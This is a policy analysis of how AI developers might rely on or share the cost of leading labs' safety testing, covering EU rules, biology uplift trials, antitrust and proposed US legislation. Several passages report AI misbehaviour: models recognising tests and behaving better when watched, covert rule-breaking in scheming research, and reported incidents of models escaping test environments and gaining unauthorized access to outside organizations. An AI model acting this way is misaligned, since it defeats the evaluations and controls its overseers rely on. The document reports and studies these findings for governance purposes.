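Safety evidence can stop applying even to the model it came from when the developer gives that model new tools. In *Safety Devolution in AI Agents* (2025), Yu, Stroebl and colleagues compared models with no outside sources, with access to Wikipedia and with access to the open web. As access widened, the models generally refused fewer harmful requests and showed more bias. Some safety-trained models with web access behaved worse than models that had neither safety training nor outside sources.

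Under the Code, a developer may have to update its Model Report when a model gets additional tools, further training or more computing power to work through each answer. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. When developers compare models, the Code counts each version as a separate model, so a comparison between two chatbots does not automatically cover the same chatbots once they can browse the web and run programs.

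A more basic problem is that some models can tell when someone is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sets of tests and real conversations, and asked models to tell the two apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts, warned that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

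In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found evidence that a model can behave differently when it recognizes a test. They trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often about whether it was being tested, and its behavior changed when the researchers changed how strongly it believed that it was. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognizing the tests.

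A model's ability to recognize tests can undermine a comparison between two models. Suppose that neither misbehaves when it recognizes a test, but that when they don't recognize one, Model A misbehaves 10% of the time and Model B 40%. If Model A recognizes 20% of tests and Model B recognizes 80%, both will misbehave in 8% of tests.

Model A's test result: 80% × 10% = 8%

Model B's test result: 20% × 40% = 8%

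The two models have the same score, but if neither mistakes real use for a test, Model B misbehaves four times as often with real users. A larger benchmark would not reveal the difference, because the error comes from the models' behavior, not the sample size.

The Code requires developers to use methods that reduce the risk of deception during evaluations, and this applies to the benchmarks in Appendix 2. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, read the model's reasoning, or look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test. These methods work much better for someone with full access to both models, which is a good reason for the Code's visibility condition. They also make it harder to justify using a light-weight benchmark to measure a model's tendencies than to measure its knowledge of a subject such as biology.

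### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2, 2026. Its new powers cover the duty of developers of the most advanced models to address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Gao Ya (2026), writing for the Chinese business news site Yicai, lists powers to request information, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million.

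The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The Commission asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Appendix 2 can waive that access, so a developer relying on the appendix would presumably have to defend its comparison in its reply.

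Later requests followed two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was still describing the Commission's questions to the two companies.

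Incidents like these could also cost a model its status as a reference under Appendix 2. A serious incident may give a developer reasonable grounds to doubt that the reference model's risks are acceptable, and the model would then lose that status. Any developer that had relied on it for another model would have six months to find a new reference or complete the missing work. Under the Code, an incident involving a similar model is also a possible reason to update a Model Report.

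No developer appears to have said publicly that it has relied on Appendix 2, and the AI Office has not announced a decision on how to apply it. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included a section on similarly safe models in an example safety framework that developers can adapt. Some developers may already have used the exemption without anyone outside the AI Office knowing. They do not have to publish in full the report that justifies the comparison, and if the model qualifies, they do not have to publish even a summary.

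## Which parts of AI leaders' safety work could followers use?

A follower can seldom use a leader's test results to prove that its own model is safe, but it can use other parts of the leader's safety work. Leaders' safety work falls into four kinds: results about a particular model, methods and tools for testing, safeguards, and incident reports.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection AI, an American start-up, used other organizations' safety work on Beam, its first open-weight model. Reflection followed a method published by OpenAI to teach Beam to refuse dangerous requests. It tested Beam's knowledge of biology with question sets from the nonprofit SecureBio, and used Petri, an auditing tool first released by Anthropic, to check whether Beam would resist human control. Reflection saved the cost of developing the method and the tests, but it had to run every test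 on Beam itself.

### What each kind is worth to a follower

| Kind of work | Use to a follower | Already public? | What sharing could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results about one model | Shows which hazards to test for, but not that another model is safe | Partly, in summaries | The model's weaknesses and how the leader trained it |
| Testing methods and tools | High, because a follower can run them on its own model | Often, though some question sets are restricted | Test answers and hazardous details |
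| Safeguards | High, after adaptation and new tests | Many training methods, few working filters | Ways around the safeguard, and commercial know-how |
| Incident reports | High if the follower could suffer the same failure | Sometimes | Unrepaired flaws and legal liability |

Most public results appear in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers disclosed about outside testing of models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI and Anthropic named their testers. Google DeepMind and xAI had commissioned tests but did not name the testers, and the institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. OpenAI had the final say over which of its testers' findings went into its system cards, so followers who read the cards see only the findings it agreed to include.

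Testing tools are easier to reuse, since developers can run an old test on a new model. But some tests lose their value once they circulate, because developers may train their models on the questions. Others are dangerous to publish. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that a client asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder version of a well-known hacking test. To build it, EquiStamp would have to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Anyone who obtained the finished test could use those flaws in a real attack, so its owner could share it only under tight control.

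Safeguards take more work to transfer. Reflection AI used a version of OpenAI's method, deliberative alignment, but had to write its own safety policy and generate its own training examples. In this method, a model receives the written policy and produces several answers to each request, with its reasoning. A second model discards the answers that help with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. In Reflection's version, another model then rewrites the reasoning so that it does not simply recite the policy. The developer trains its model on the remaining examples without showing it the policy, so the model has to learn the principles.

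The same safety training can also give different results in different models. When Reflection used one set of training data on a model five times as large, an early test showed 49% fewer refusals of harmless requests and slightly worse handling of harmful ones. If a safeguard's performance changes this much within one company, a follower can't assume a leader's figures will hold for its own model.

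Publishing a method doesn't ensure that other developers use it, either. Reflection gave Beam and twelve other open models 398 high-risk biology requests that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse. Beam refused 65% of them, but ten of the thirteen models refused at most 36%. Lack of access to published techniques probably doesn't fully explain the low refusal rates. The developers may have followed different policies.

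Incident reports cost little to produce compared with a clinical trial, and they are most useful when they arrive quickly. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during safety testing, as Axios notes. Any follower planning a similar hacking test would want to know how the models got out. But the company that had the accident has reasons to keep quiet, since the details could help an attacker or a plaintiff.

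### The nearest thing to a clinical trial

The most expensive safety results come from controlled studies of whether a model helps people carry out dangerous biological work. Researchers call this help uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such study in a physical laboratory, which the research organization Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025.

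The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone and without instruction, and the people who judged their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

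Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without AI, though a difference that large could have arisen by chance. Combining all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

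This is reassuring but far from proof that the models were harmless. The researchers had planned for many more people to finish. With so few successes, the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis.

METR (2026), whose staff helped to run the trial, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. The total is far less than the average of $467 million spent on clinical trials per approved drug, and is comparable to the cost of a good benchmark. METR estimates that one set of virology questions cost $0.4 million to create and that a broader biology benchmark cost $2.9 million.

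### What a second developer would have to repeat

Another developer that wanted the same evidence for its own model could reuse the tasks, laboratory procedures, rules for judging success and method of analysis. It would also know roughly how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about before the trial. But it would need new participants to use the new model. It should probably also recruit a new comparison group, since people from another city or a later year might perform differently.

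Participants in the AI group of the original trial could switch freely among three companies' products, including two that OpenAI and Anthropic released while the trial was running. Anthropic therefore cannot cite the result as a measurement of Claude alone, and a fourth company, whose products were not in the trial, has even less basis for citing it as evidence about its own model.

Developers in a joint trial could each have their own group and share one comparison group. METR says most of the costs are fixed, so adding a model is straightforward once the organizers have recruited participants. A hypothetical split of the $1.9 million is $1.3 million in fixed costs and $0.3 million per group.

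| Developers | Cost of separate trials | Cost of one joint trial | Each developer's equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.9 million | $1.9 million | $1.9 million |
| 2 | $3.8 million | $2.2 million | $1.1 million |
| 3 | $5.7 million | $2.5 million | $0.83 million |
| 5 | $9.5 million | $3.1 million | $0.62 million |

A joint trial is difficult for followers to join because it requires all the models to be ready at once, and a follower's model by definition arrives late. Developers also release models faster than laboratories can test them. METR counted four new leading models that appeared while the trial was under way, and companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release.

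METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether benchmarks predict real uplift, and using the benchmarks to assess each new model between trials. If this worked, it would come close to a bioequivalence test, since a cheap measurement would stand in for an expensive trial. METR limits the proposal to releases that a developer can largely reverse, which excludes open-weight models.

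So far the benchmarks have been a poor guide to laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet novices with access to o3 and similar models completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than those without. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found, however, that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based problems as novices with only the internet.

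Developers' own studies are hard to compare, too. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing studies define novices, baselines and scoring differently. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In the paper's own study, Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights asked non-experts to write attack plans with and without a model. The results confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

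Reflection AI also hired Nemesys to help design the scoring for a much smaller study. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Seventeen of the twenty scored zero. The Kimi group's average was higher, 6.6 against 0.4, but one person accounted for about 85% of its points. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices. The low scores support that conclusion for this task, but with so many zeros, the study provides little basis for comparing the two models.

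Amazon and Reflection used the same contractor, but neither could have used the other's result. Amazon required participants in its biology study to have taken a relevant college course, and compared its model with ordinary internet research. Reflection recruited people with less scientific background and compared Beam with a rival's model. Companies would have to agree on a common study design before they could share results.

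### Relying on a leader's warning

Followers already rely informally on leaders' safety work to some extent, though this makes the followers' duties heavier. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that any developer may copy. Its biological and chemical risk tier covers models whose expert-level guidance makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. METR notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each decided, as a precaution, that one of their models might have reached such a level. A follower using the template presumes that its own model belongs in the same tier if it scores about as well as those models on biological-risk benchmarks.

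The follower must then check the identity of users who want advanced help with biology, monitor for misuse, install filters and test them for thousands of hours. It may not publish the model's weights. It can avoid these requirements by producing better evidence, such as a laboratory study showing that the model does not provide the feared uplift.

A follower needs less proof to rely on a leader's finding of danger than a generic drug maker needs to rely on the original drug's data. If the benchmark overstates the danger, the follower spends money on safeguards it did not need, whereas relying on a finding of safety from a benchmark that understated the danger would put the public at risk. A rough comparison can therefore justify extra caution even when it is too weak to justify an exemption.

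METR's template compares a model with those that leaders restricted, but Reflection AI used similar benchmarks to judge whether its model, Beam, added to what anyone could already download. Beam scored 61% on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the highest of thirteen open models and above the 31% reference score for human experts. Reflection still rated the biological risk as limited, partly because other open models could already do about as much. Under this approach, each open release makes the next one easier to justify.

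### What developers share and what they hold back

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, considers this a useful precedent, but one limited to models already on the market. An exchange like this can reveal a danger that one company's tests miss. But each company learned about the other's model, and a third company could not use that evidence.

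The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a more regular exchange. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in AI models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. According to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged details of security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures.

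Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they exchange only for safety and security, for instance to improve a filter or design a test. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also separates this exchange from mandatory incident reports to a government, and warns that companies will share less if joining a discussion can trigger a legal duty to report.

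The published terms don't involve payment. Members in effect trade information with each other, which suits companies of similar ability. The arrangement does little for followers outside the group, such as Reflection or Moonshot. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading developers, but a newcomer with little to offer has no right to join.

Developers also keep some safety research to themselves. The 2025 essay *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from people who have worked at the leading companies. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. A current OpenAI researcher said that most work on the most serious risks is published. The *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Anthropic researchers said they were generally free to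 publish if they had the time.

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this work. Writing a good paper takes weeks, and some findings would help attackers or speed up the development of more capable models. But the essay also suggests commercial motives, such as wanting to be known as the only safe developer or to be ready for stricter laws before competitors are. There is little evidence of these motives in AI. The evidence is better for self-driving cars, where a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues found that people in the industry regarded crash data as a competitive advantage.

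### The antitrust problem

Companies that do want to cooperate may worry about antitrust law, which protects competition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output without considering whether they had any benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

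Joint safety testing would usually fall under the rule of reason, and Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most of it. The legal risk grows if companies test unreleased models, because the information they exchange could reveal launch dates or product plans. An agreement to pause development when a model fails a test is riskier still, because a court could treat it as a limit on output. Defending against even a weak lawsuit is expensive, and competitors, customers and the government can all sue. In December 2024 the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew the guidelines that had explained how they judged cooperation between competitors.

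Felstead proposes several remedies:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already applies the rule of reason to joint research and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The amendment would cover pauses for safety reasons.
- Congress could exempt the sharing of information about serious AI risks, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015.
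- The agencies could issue new guidelines that say which kinds of safety cooperation they consider lawful.

A later article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), adds that companies could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. It also suggests that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models. Ordinary commercial secrecy would explain this equally well.

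New guidelines look like the most useful first step, because they need no vote in Congress and the existing research law probably covers joint testing already. The Forum's exchange, the joint evaluation and the Active Site trial, which the Forum helped to fund, all went ahead without a new exemption, so antitrust law explains at most part of why developers share so little. An exemption would also only permit cooperation, and the leaders could still leave followers out. Felstead notes that companies would not break antitrust law if they paused because a statute required them to. The same reasoning should protect a leader that shared its tests because the law required it.

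### Which kind could carry a price?

Drug and chemical regulators deal with studies that someone can identify and cost, and that a later company can use to meet its own legal duty. An AI leader's results about its own model can also be identified and costed, but a follower usually can't use them to meet its own duty. For example, Reflection could not have satisfied a regulator with a trial of Claude, however much Anthropic had spent on it.

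Safeguards are useful to followers, but their cost is hard to separate from the cost of building the product. For example, safety examples made up 1.6% of one of Beam's training datasets, but nobody could say with confidence what share of Reflection's total costs that represents. Safeguards are closer to a technology that companies license than to a safety study. Incident reports are a poor candidate for cost sharing for different reasons: charging for them would discourage followers from reading warnings that protect everyone, and the accident was not an investment by the leader.

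The closest equivalent to shared chemical test data is AI leaders' testing methods and tools, especially the reusable parts of a human study: its tasks, scoring rules, laboratory procedures and comparison-group results. The study's organizers can add up what these parts cost, and a follower can use them to test its own model. But a chemical company that buys a letter of access gets the right to use a finished result, whereas an AI developer would be buying the means to produce one and would then have to pay for its own test.

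Sharing costs would also often mean paying someone other than the leader. SecureBio created the biology tests that Reflection used, and Active Site ran the laboratory trial with money from the Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. A rule requiring automatic payment to the first company to reach a given capability level would leave out many of those who did the work.

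## What would a rule making AI followers pay look like, and would it work?

A rule could make followers pay for the reusable parts of a leader's safety testing, which they would then run on their own models. Chemical companies accept a similar charge because they cannot sell without the data. Most AI developers can release a model without anyone's approval, so they have no comparable reason to pay.

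### Earlier comparisons with drugs and chemicals

Comparisons of AI with medicines often focus on approval, as Carpenter and Ezell did in *An FDA for AI?*, but Dodds (2020) looked at data sharing in *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*. Dodds described how REACH gets companies to share tests and how US law lets them charge for the use of their studies, then applied both ideas to well-defined uses of AI, such as facial recognition and self-driving vehicles. Companies would register their systems, test them by agreed methods, and share the cost of collecting data and testing standard models. They might later also have to let others reuse their trained models, much as drug companies eventually face generics.

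Dodds called this a thought experiment and did not suggest a price. Much of it was about pooling data so that fewer companies would need to collect it, and Dodds thought it would work best where companies need similar data. A chatbot with thousands of uses fits that description badly, but a test for one danger, such as help with biological weapons, fits it better.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) offers a more developed proposal for spreading costs among AI companies, in this case the costs of accidents. If a leading developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other leading developers would have to cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its own riskiness, which a formula would estimate from figures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. The scheme is modeled on the state funds that pay an insurer's customers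 when the insurer fails.

Such a rule might lead developers to give their tests away. Friedman points out that safety tools are hard to profit from because others can easily copy them. But a company that shares its rivals' liability gains when their models become safer. Suppose a leader expects that sharing its $20 million set of tests would prevent $60 million in damages that rivals would otherwise leave unpaid. If the leader had to cover 40% of those damages, sharing would save it $24 million, more than the tests cost. Friedman accepts that the scheme would do little if courts rarely held the responsible developer liable.

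Neither writer would charge a follower for using a leader's tests. The possible charges compared below are adapted from drug, pesticide and chemical law.

### Why payment depends on approval

Without an approval requirement, a leader's tests have no legal value to a follower. The follower might still want them to find dangers in its own model, but it can buy them by contract or use free tests.

US states have concentrated on making developers publish information. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, described California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. The research center CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, sees an emerging consensus, including in state bills, on having developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Frontier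 AI Goes Federal*, finds similar duties in the Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026. A follower can meet such a duty by publishing its own framework, which it can model on a leader's without paying.

In 2026 President Trump issued an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of the most advanced models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in disguise. When Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu) also describes using an export law as awkward, though Lieu wants stronger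 powers to shut down dangerous systems.

Londoño complains that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. That secrecy would also rule out reliance, because a follower cannot cite the kind of evidence that satisfied the government if the government never says what it was.

Lawmakers have since proposed explicit powers to stop a release. A Senate draft in September would have let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had criticized the July version of the House's FRONTIER Act for leaving developers to decide whether to release a model that posed a serious threat. The revised version would let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that two newer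 proposals would also do this. One is the SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors published an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The other is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to December 3.

| Law or proposal | Before a model's release | Power to stop the release |
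|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer publishes safety information | No approval requirement |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organizations assess the model, without binding federal safety standards | The government can block a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators test the model against government standards | The government can block a dangerous model |
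| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations assess the model, and the developer needs approval | The government can withhold approval |

None of the three federal proposals is law. Only the MONITOR Act would require approval for every advanced model, though the SAFE AI Act comes close, with compulsory standards and a power to block. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues mention no provision in any of the bills for relying on another developer's tests or sharing their cost.

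Who does the testing also affects whether a leader has anything to sell. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would presumably own the tests they developed. Under the other two bills, an independent organization could build a test once, use it for several clients, and spread the cost across their fees. Something like this may start soon, because the White House has given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. A payment rule would matter mainly for tests that a leader had built or paid for itself.

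### Four designs

The designs differ in who holds the tests, who sets the price and when a follower may enter the market. All of them still require the follower's own model to pass the tests.

| Design | Who holds the tests | Who sets the price | When the follower may enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | The leader | The leader, which can refuse to sell | When the period ends, or once it has equivalent tests of its own |
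| Pesticide-style payment | The leader, with a copy at the regulator | The companies or an arbitrator | As soon as it has offered to pay and its model passes |
| REACH-style joint filing | The group of developers | The group, under cost rules, with equal shares if they disagree | After it agrees on a share, or the regulator grants access |
| Levy for public testing | A public agency | The legislature | As soon as its model passes |

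Of the four designs, exclusivity would do the most to undermine good testing in AI. A generic drug company that waits for the originator's exclusivity to end loses time, but the safety evidence already exists. An AI follower that cannot use a leader's tests may build worse ones in a hurry, and the leader has a reason to keep its methods secret.

### What a $20 million set of tests would cost each developer

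Suppose a leader spends $20 million on reusable tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons, and a regulator accepts them. The tests stay useful for two years. Three followers, each with 5% of the market, want to use them. Building equivalent tests would delay a follower by three months, and each month of delay would cost it $10 million in profit. These figures are assumptions for illustration.

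Equal shares come to $5 million for each of the four developers. The pro-rata formula that Rius Sanjuan and colleagues proposed for medicines, with two years in place of five, gives a much smaller bill for each follower:

$20 million × 1/2 × 5% = $500,000 a year, or $1 million in total.

A value-based price could reach the full $30 million that a follower gains by avoiding the delay.

| Rule | Cost to each follower | What the leader recovers | What the leader bears |
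|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity for three months | $30 million in lost profit | Nothing from followers, but more sales while they wait | $20 million |
| Equal shares | $5 million | $15 million | $5 million |
| Pro-rata shares | $1 million | $3 million | $17 million |
| Value-based price | Up to $30 million | Up to $90 million | Nothing, and it could gain $70 million |
| Levy by market share | $1 million, paid to an agency | Nothing, because the agency builds the tests | $17 million |

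A small follower that expects to earn $4 million from its model would enter under the pro-rata rule but stay out if it had to pay an equal share. Equal shares can be even harder to afford if followers join one at a time and are refunded as others join, as under REACH. The first follower then pays $10 million and gets half of it back only after the other two have joined.

The value-based price can exceed the whole cost of the tests, as the butylate award for pesticide data did, but it need not exclude every small company. If a month's delay would cost a follower only $1 million, its bill would be $3 million, less than an equal share. But an arbitrator would have to estimate the profit each company would have lost from a delay, and a flat charge of $30 million would exclude the small company.

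A levy by market share costs each developer the same as the pro-rata rule, but an agency can collect the money before it builds the tests, so the leader no longer depends on followers to appear and pay. Market share works poorly for charging developers that give their models away, since they may have few sales. Research spending would be a better basis for charging them, and the July FRONTIER Act used it to decide which companies to cover, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

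General taxes can also fund public testing. *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that the June draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. If developers paid that sum in proportion to market share, a follower with 5% of the market would owe $5 million a year. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argues that because there are only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. It also warns that a testing requirement is only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allow, since they must keep up with new models.

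### Would payment lead to more testing?

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues warn in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that free riding may leave the world with too little AI safety. A rule making followers pay would let a leader capture more of the benefit from its tests.

How much this would matter depends on who built the tests and why. A leader that needs approval has to test anyway, and a company that spends billions of dollars on computing is unlikely to test more just to recover $15 million. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "privileged group", whose members gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. They are writing about states, but a leading developer with a valuable model awaiting approval is in a similar position.

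Payment could matter more for a nonprofit, or for tests that no regulator requires. Such tests can be worth far more to society than to the company that pays for them. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) included incidents that cause more than $1 billion in damage in its definition of catastrophic risk. A $20 million set of tests would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of one such incident by two percentage points. But a developer might not buy the tests if it expected to pay only a small part of the damage.

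### Would payment make developers release models too soon?

Any reward for being first may also encourage haste. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, analyze this with a mathematical model of two identical companies. Each has a new AI system and can release it in the first period, in the second, or never. The main assumptions are:

- A safe system earns a profit. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe in the period when the company releases it, and the company pays only part of the damage.
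- A company that waits can test its system during the first period. The test never raises a false alarm but may miss a danger, and the rival does not see the result.
- Release reveals whether a system is safe. The company can withdraw an unsafe one without causing further damage.
- The two systems may share flaws, so one company's release can also tell the other about its own system.
- A company that enters first with a safe system keeps more than half the market if its rival enters later.

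The race is easiest to see when tests catch every danger. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and a catastrophe would cost the company 9.5 times what a sole seller earns in one period. Releasing without a test then loses money on average in the first period:

(90% × 1) − (10% × 9.5) = −0.05.

Together, the companies would earn more by waiting. But a company that goes first gains extra sales in the second period if both systems are safe. If the systems' risks are moderately correlated (0.5 in the model) and the two periods count equally, the gain from going first is the chance that both are safe, 85.5%, multiplied by the amount by which the first company's market share exceeds one half.

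| First company's later share | Gain from going first | What the companies do |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.017 | Both wait |
| 55% | 0.043 | Both wait or both release early, depending on what each expects |
| 60% | 0.086 | Both release early |

At a 60% share, the gain exceeds the expected loss of 0.05, so each company releases early whatever its rival does. At 55%, a company that releases early alone has no net gain. But if its rival also releases early, the two split the market and the expected loss falls to 0.025 each, so neither wants to be left behind. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the "fear of missing out".

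The opposite problem can arise when tests are poor and the two systems share the same flaws. One company's release then shows whether both systems are safe, so each company prefers the other to go first. Sometimes neither releases early, even though their joint profits would be higher if one did.

Nobody in the model pays for testing, so we can't use it to work out what a follower should owe, but we can use it to compare designs. A period of exclusivity would increase the advantage of going first, and so the risk of premature release. A value-based price would do the same, because the leader would profit from a rival's dependence on its tests. Cost-based payment would add much less to that advantage, because the leader would never recover more than it spent.

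Spreading better tests might not slow releases either. More accurate testing makes waiting more attractive to a company with no competitor, but Choi and colleagues find that it can make a race between two companies more or less likely. Even if followers had to pay for tests, they could still wait and learn from what happens to a leader's product after release. Paying leaders to go first would be a poor remedy for dangerous systems. In the model, when the possible harm to society is large, it is better for both companies to wait, unless the second period matters sufficiently more than the first.

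Choi and colleagues also note that the companies could reach the highest joint profit without paying each other, just by agreeing that both release early or both wait. Such an agreement can raise antitrust problems. The paper's own remedies concern liability, first-mover advantages and the similarity of AI systems. In the version with one company, the right liability is the harm divided by one plus the ratio of consumers' benefit to the company's profit. If consumers gain three times what the company earns, the company should pay a quarter of the damage, because it also ignores most of the benefit when it decides. Since governments have few ways to change market structure, Choi and colleagues think direct rules based on risk, such as the EU AI Act, may be justified.

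The analysis assumes two companies and two periods, which greatly simplifies the AI industry. Its most important assumption is that a company can withdraw an unsafe system. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot do this, because it cannot recall the copies. Releasing such a model early would still reveal the danger, but too late to prevent further harm.

### Leads that last days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and it set a record on an index that the research organization Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it by November 17. The ninety days that pesticide companies have to negotiate a price, or a three-month period of exclusivity, would have lasted many times longer than Anthropic's lead.

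This is a good reason to reject exclusivity and any rule that makes a follower settle the price before it enters. Payment after entry can still work, because a test can outlast the lead of the company that built it. The same laboratory tasks may serve several generations of models. Because a test can also go stale, the duty to pay should end when the regulator stops accepting it. Suppose the $20 million set stays useful for only six months, and a follower with 5% of the market arrives with one month left. The pro-rata formula can charge it for that month alone:

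$20 million × 1/6 × 5% = about $167,000.

When developers often take turns being first to build tests, most of the payments cancel out. If each of the four builds one $20 million set of tests and they split the cost of every set equally, each pays the others a total of $15 million and receives $15 million back. A payment rule produces net transfers only where some companies regularly build tests and others regularly use them. For the leading companies, a joint fund or trading tests directly would achieve the same result with fewer disputes.

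### Inflated bills and blocked rivals

A leader that expects reimbursement has less reason to keep its costs down. If it splits the cost equally with three followers, they pay 75 cents of every dollar it adds to the bill. If it overstates its costs by $4 million, it gains $3 million. The risk is greatest for the leader's own computing power and staff time, because no outside company bills for them. The itemized accounts that REACH requires would help, and a regulator could also approve a budget in advance or count only payments to outside testers. A levy avoids reimbursement, though the agency still has to control its own spending.

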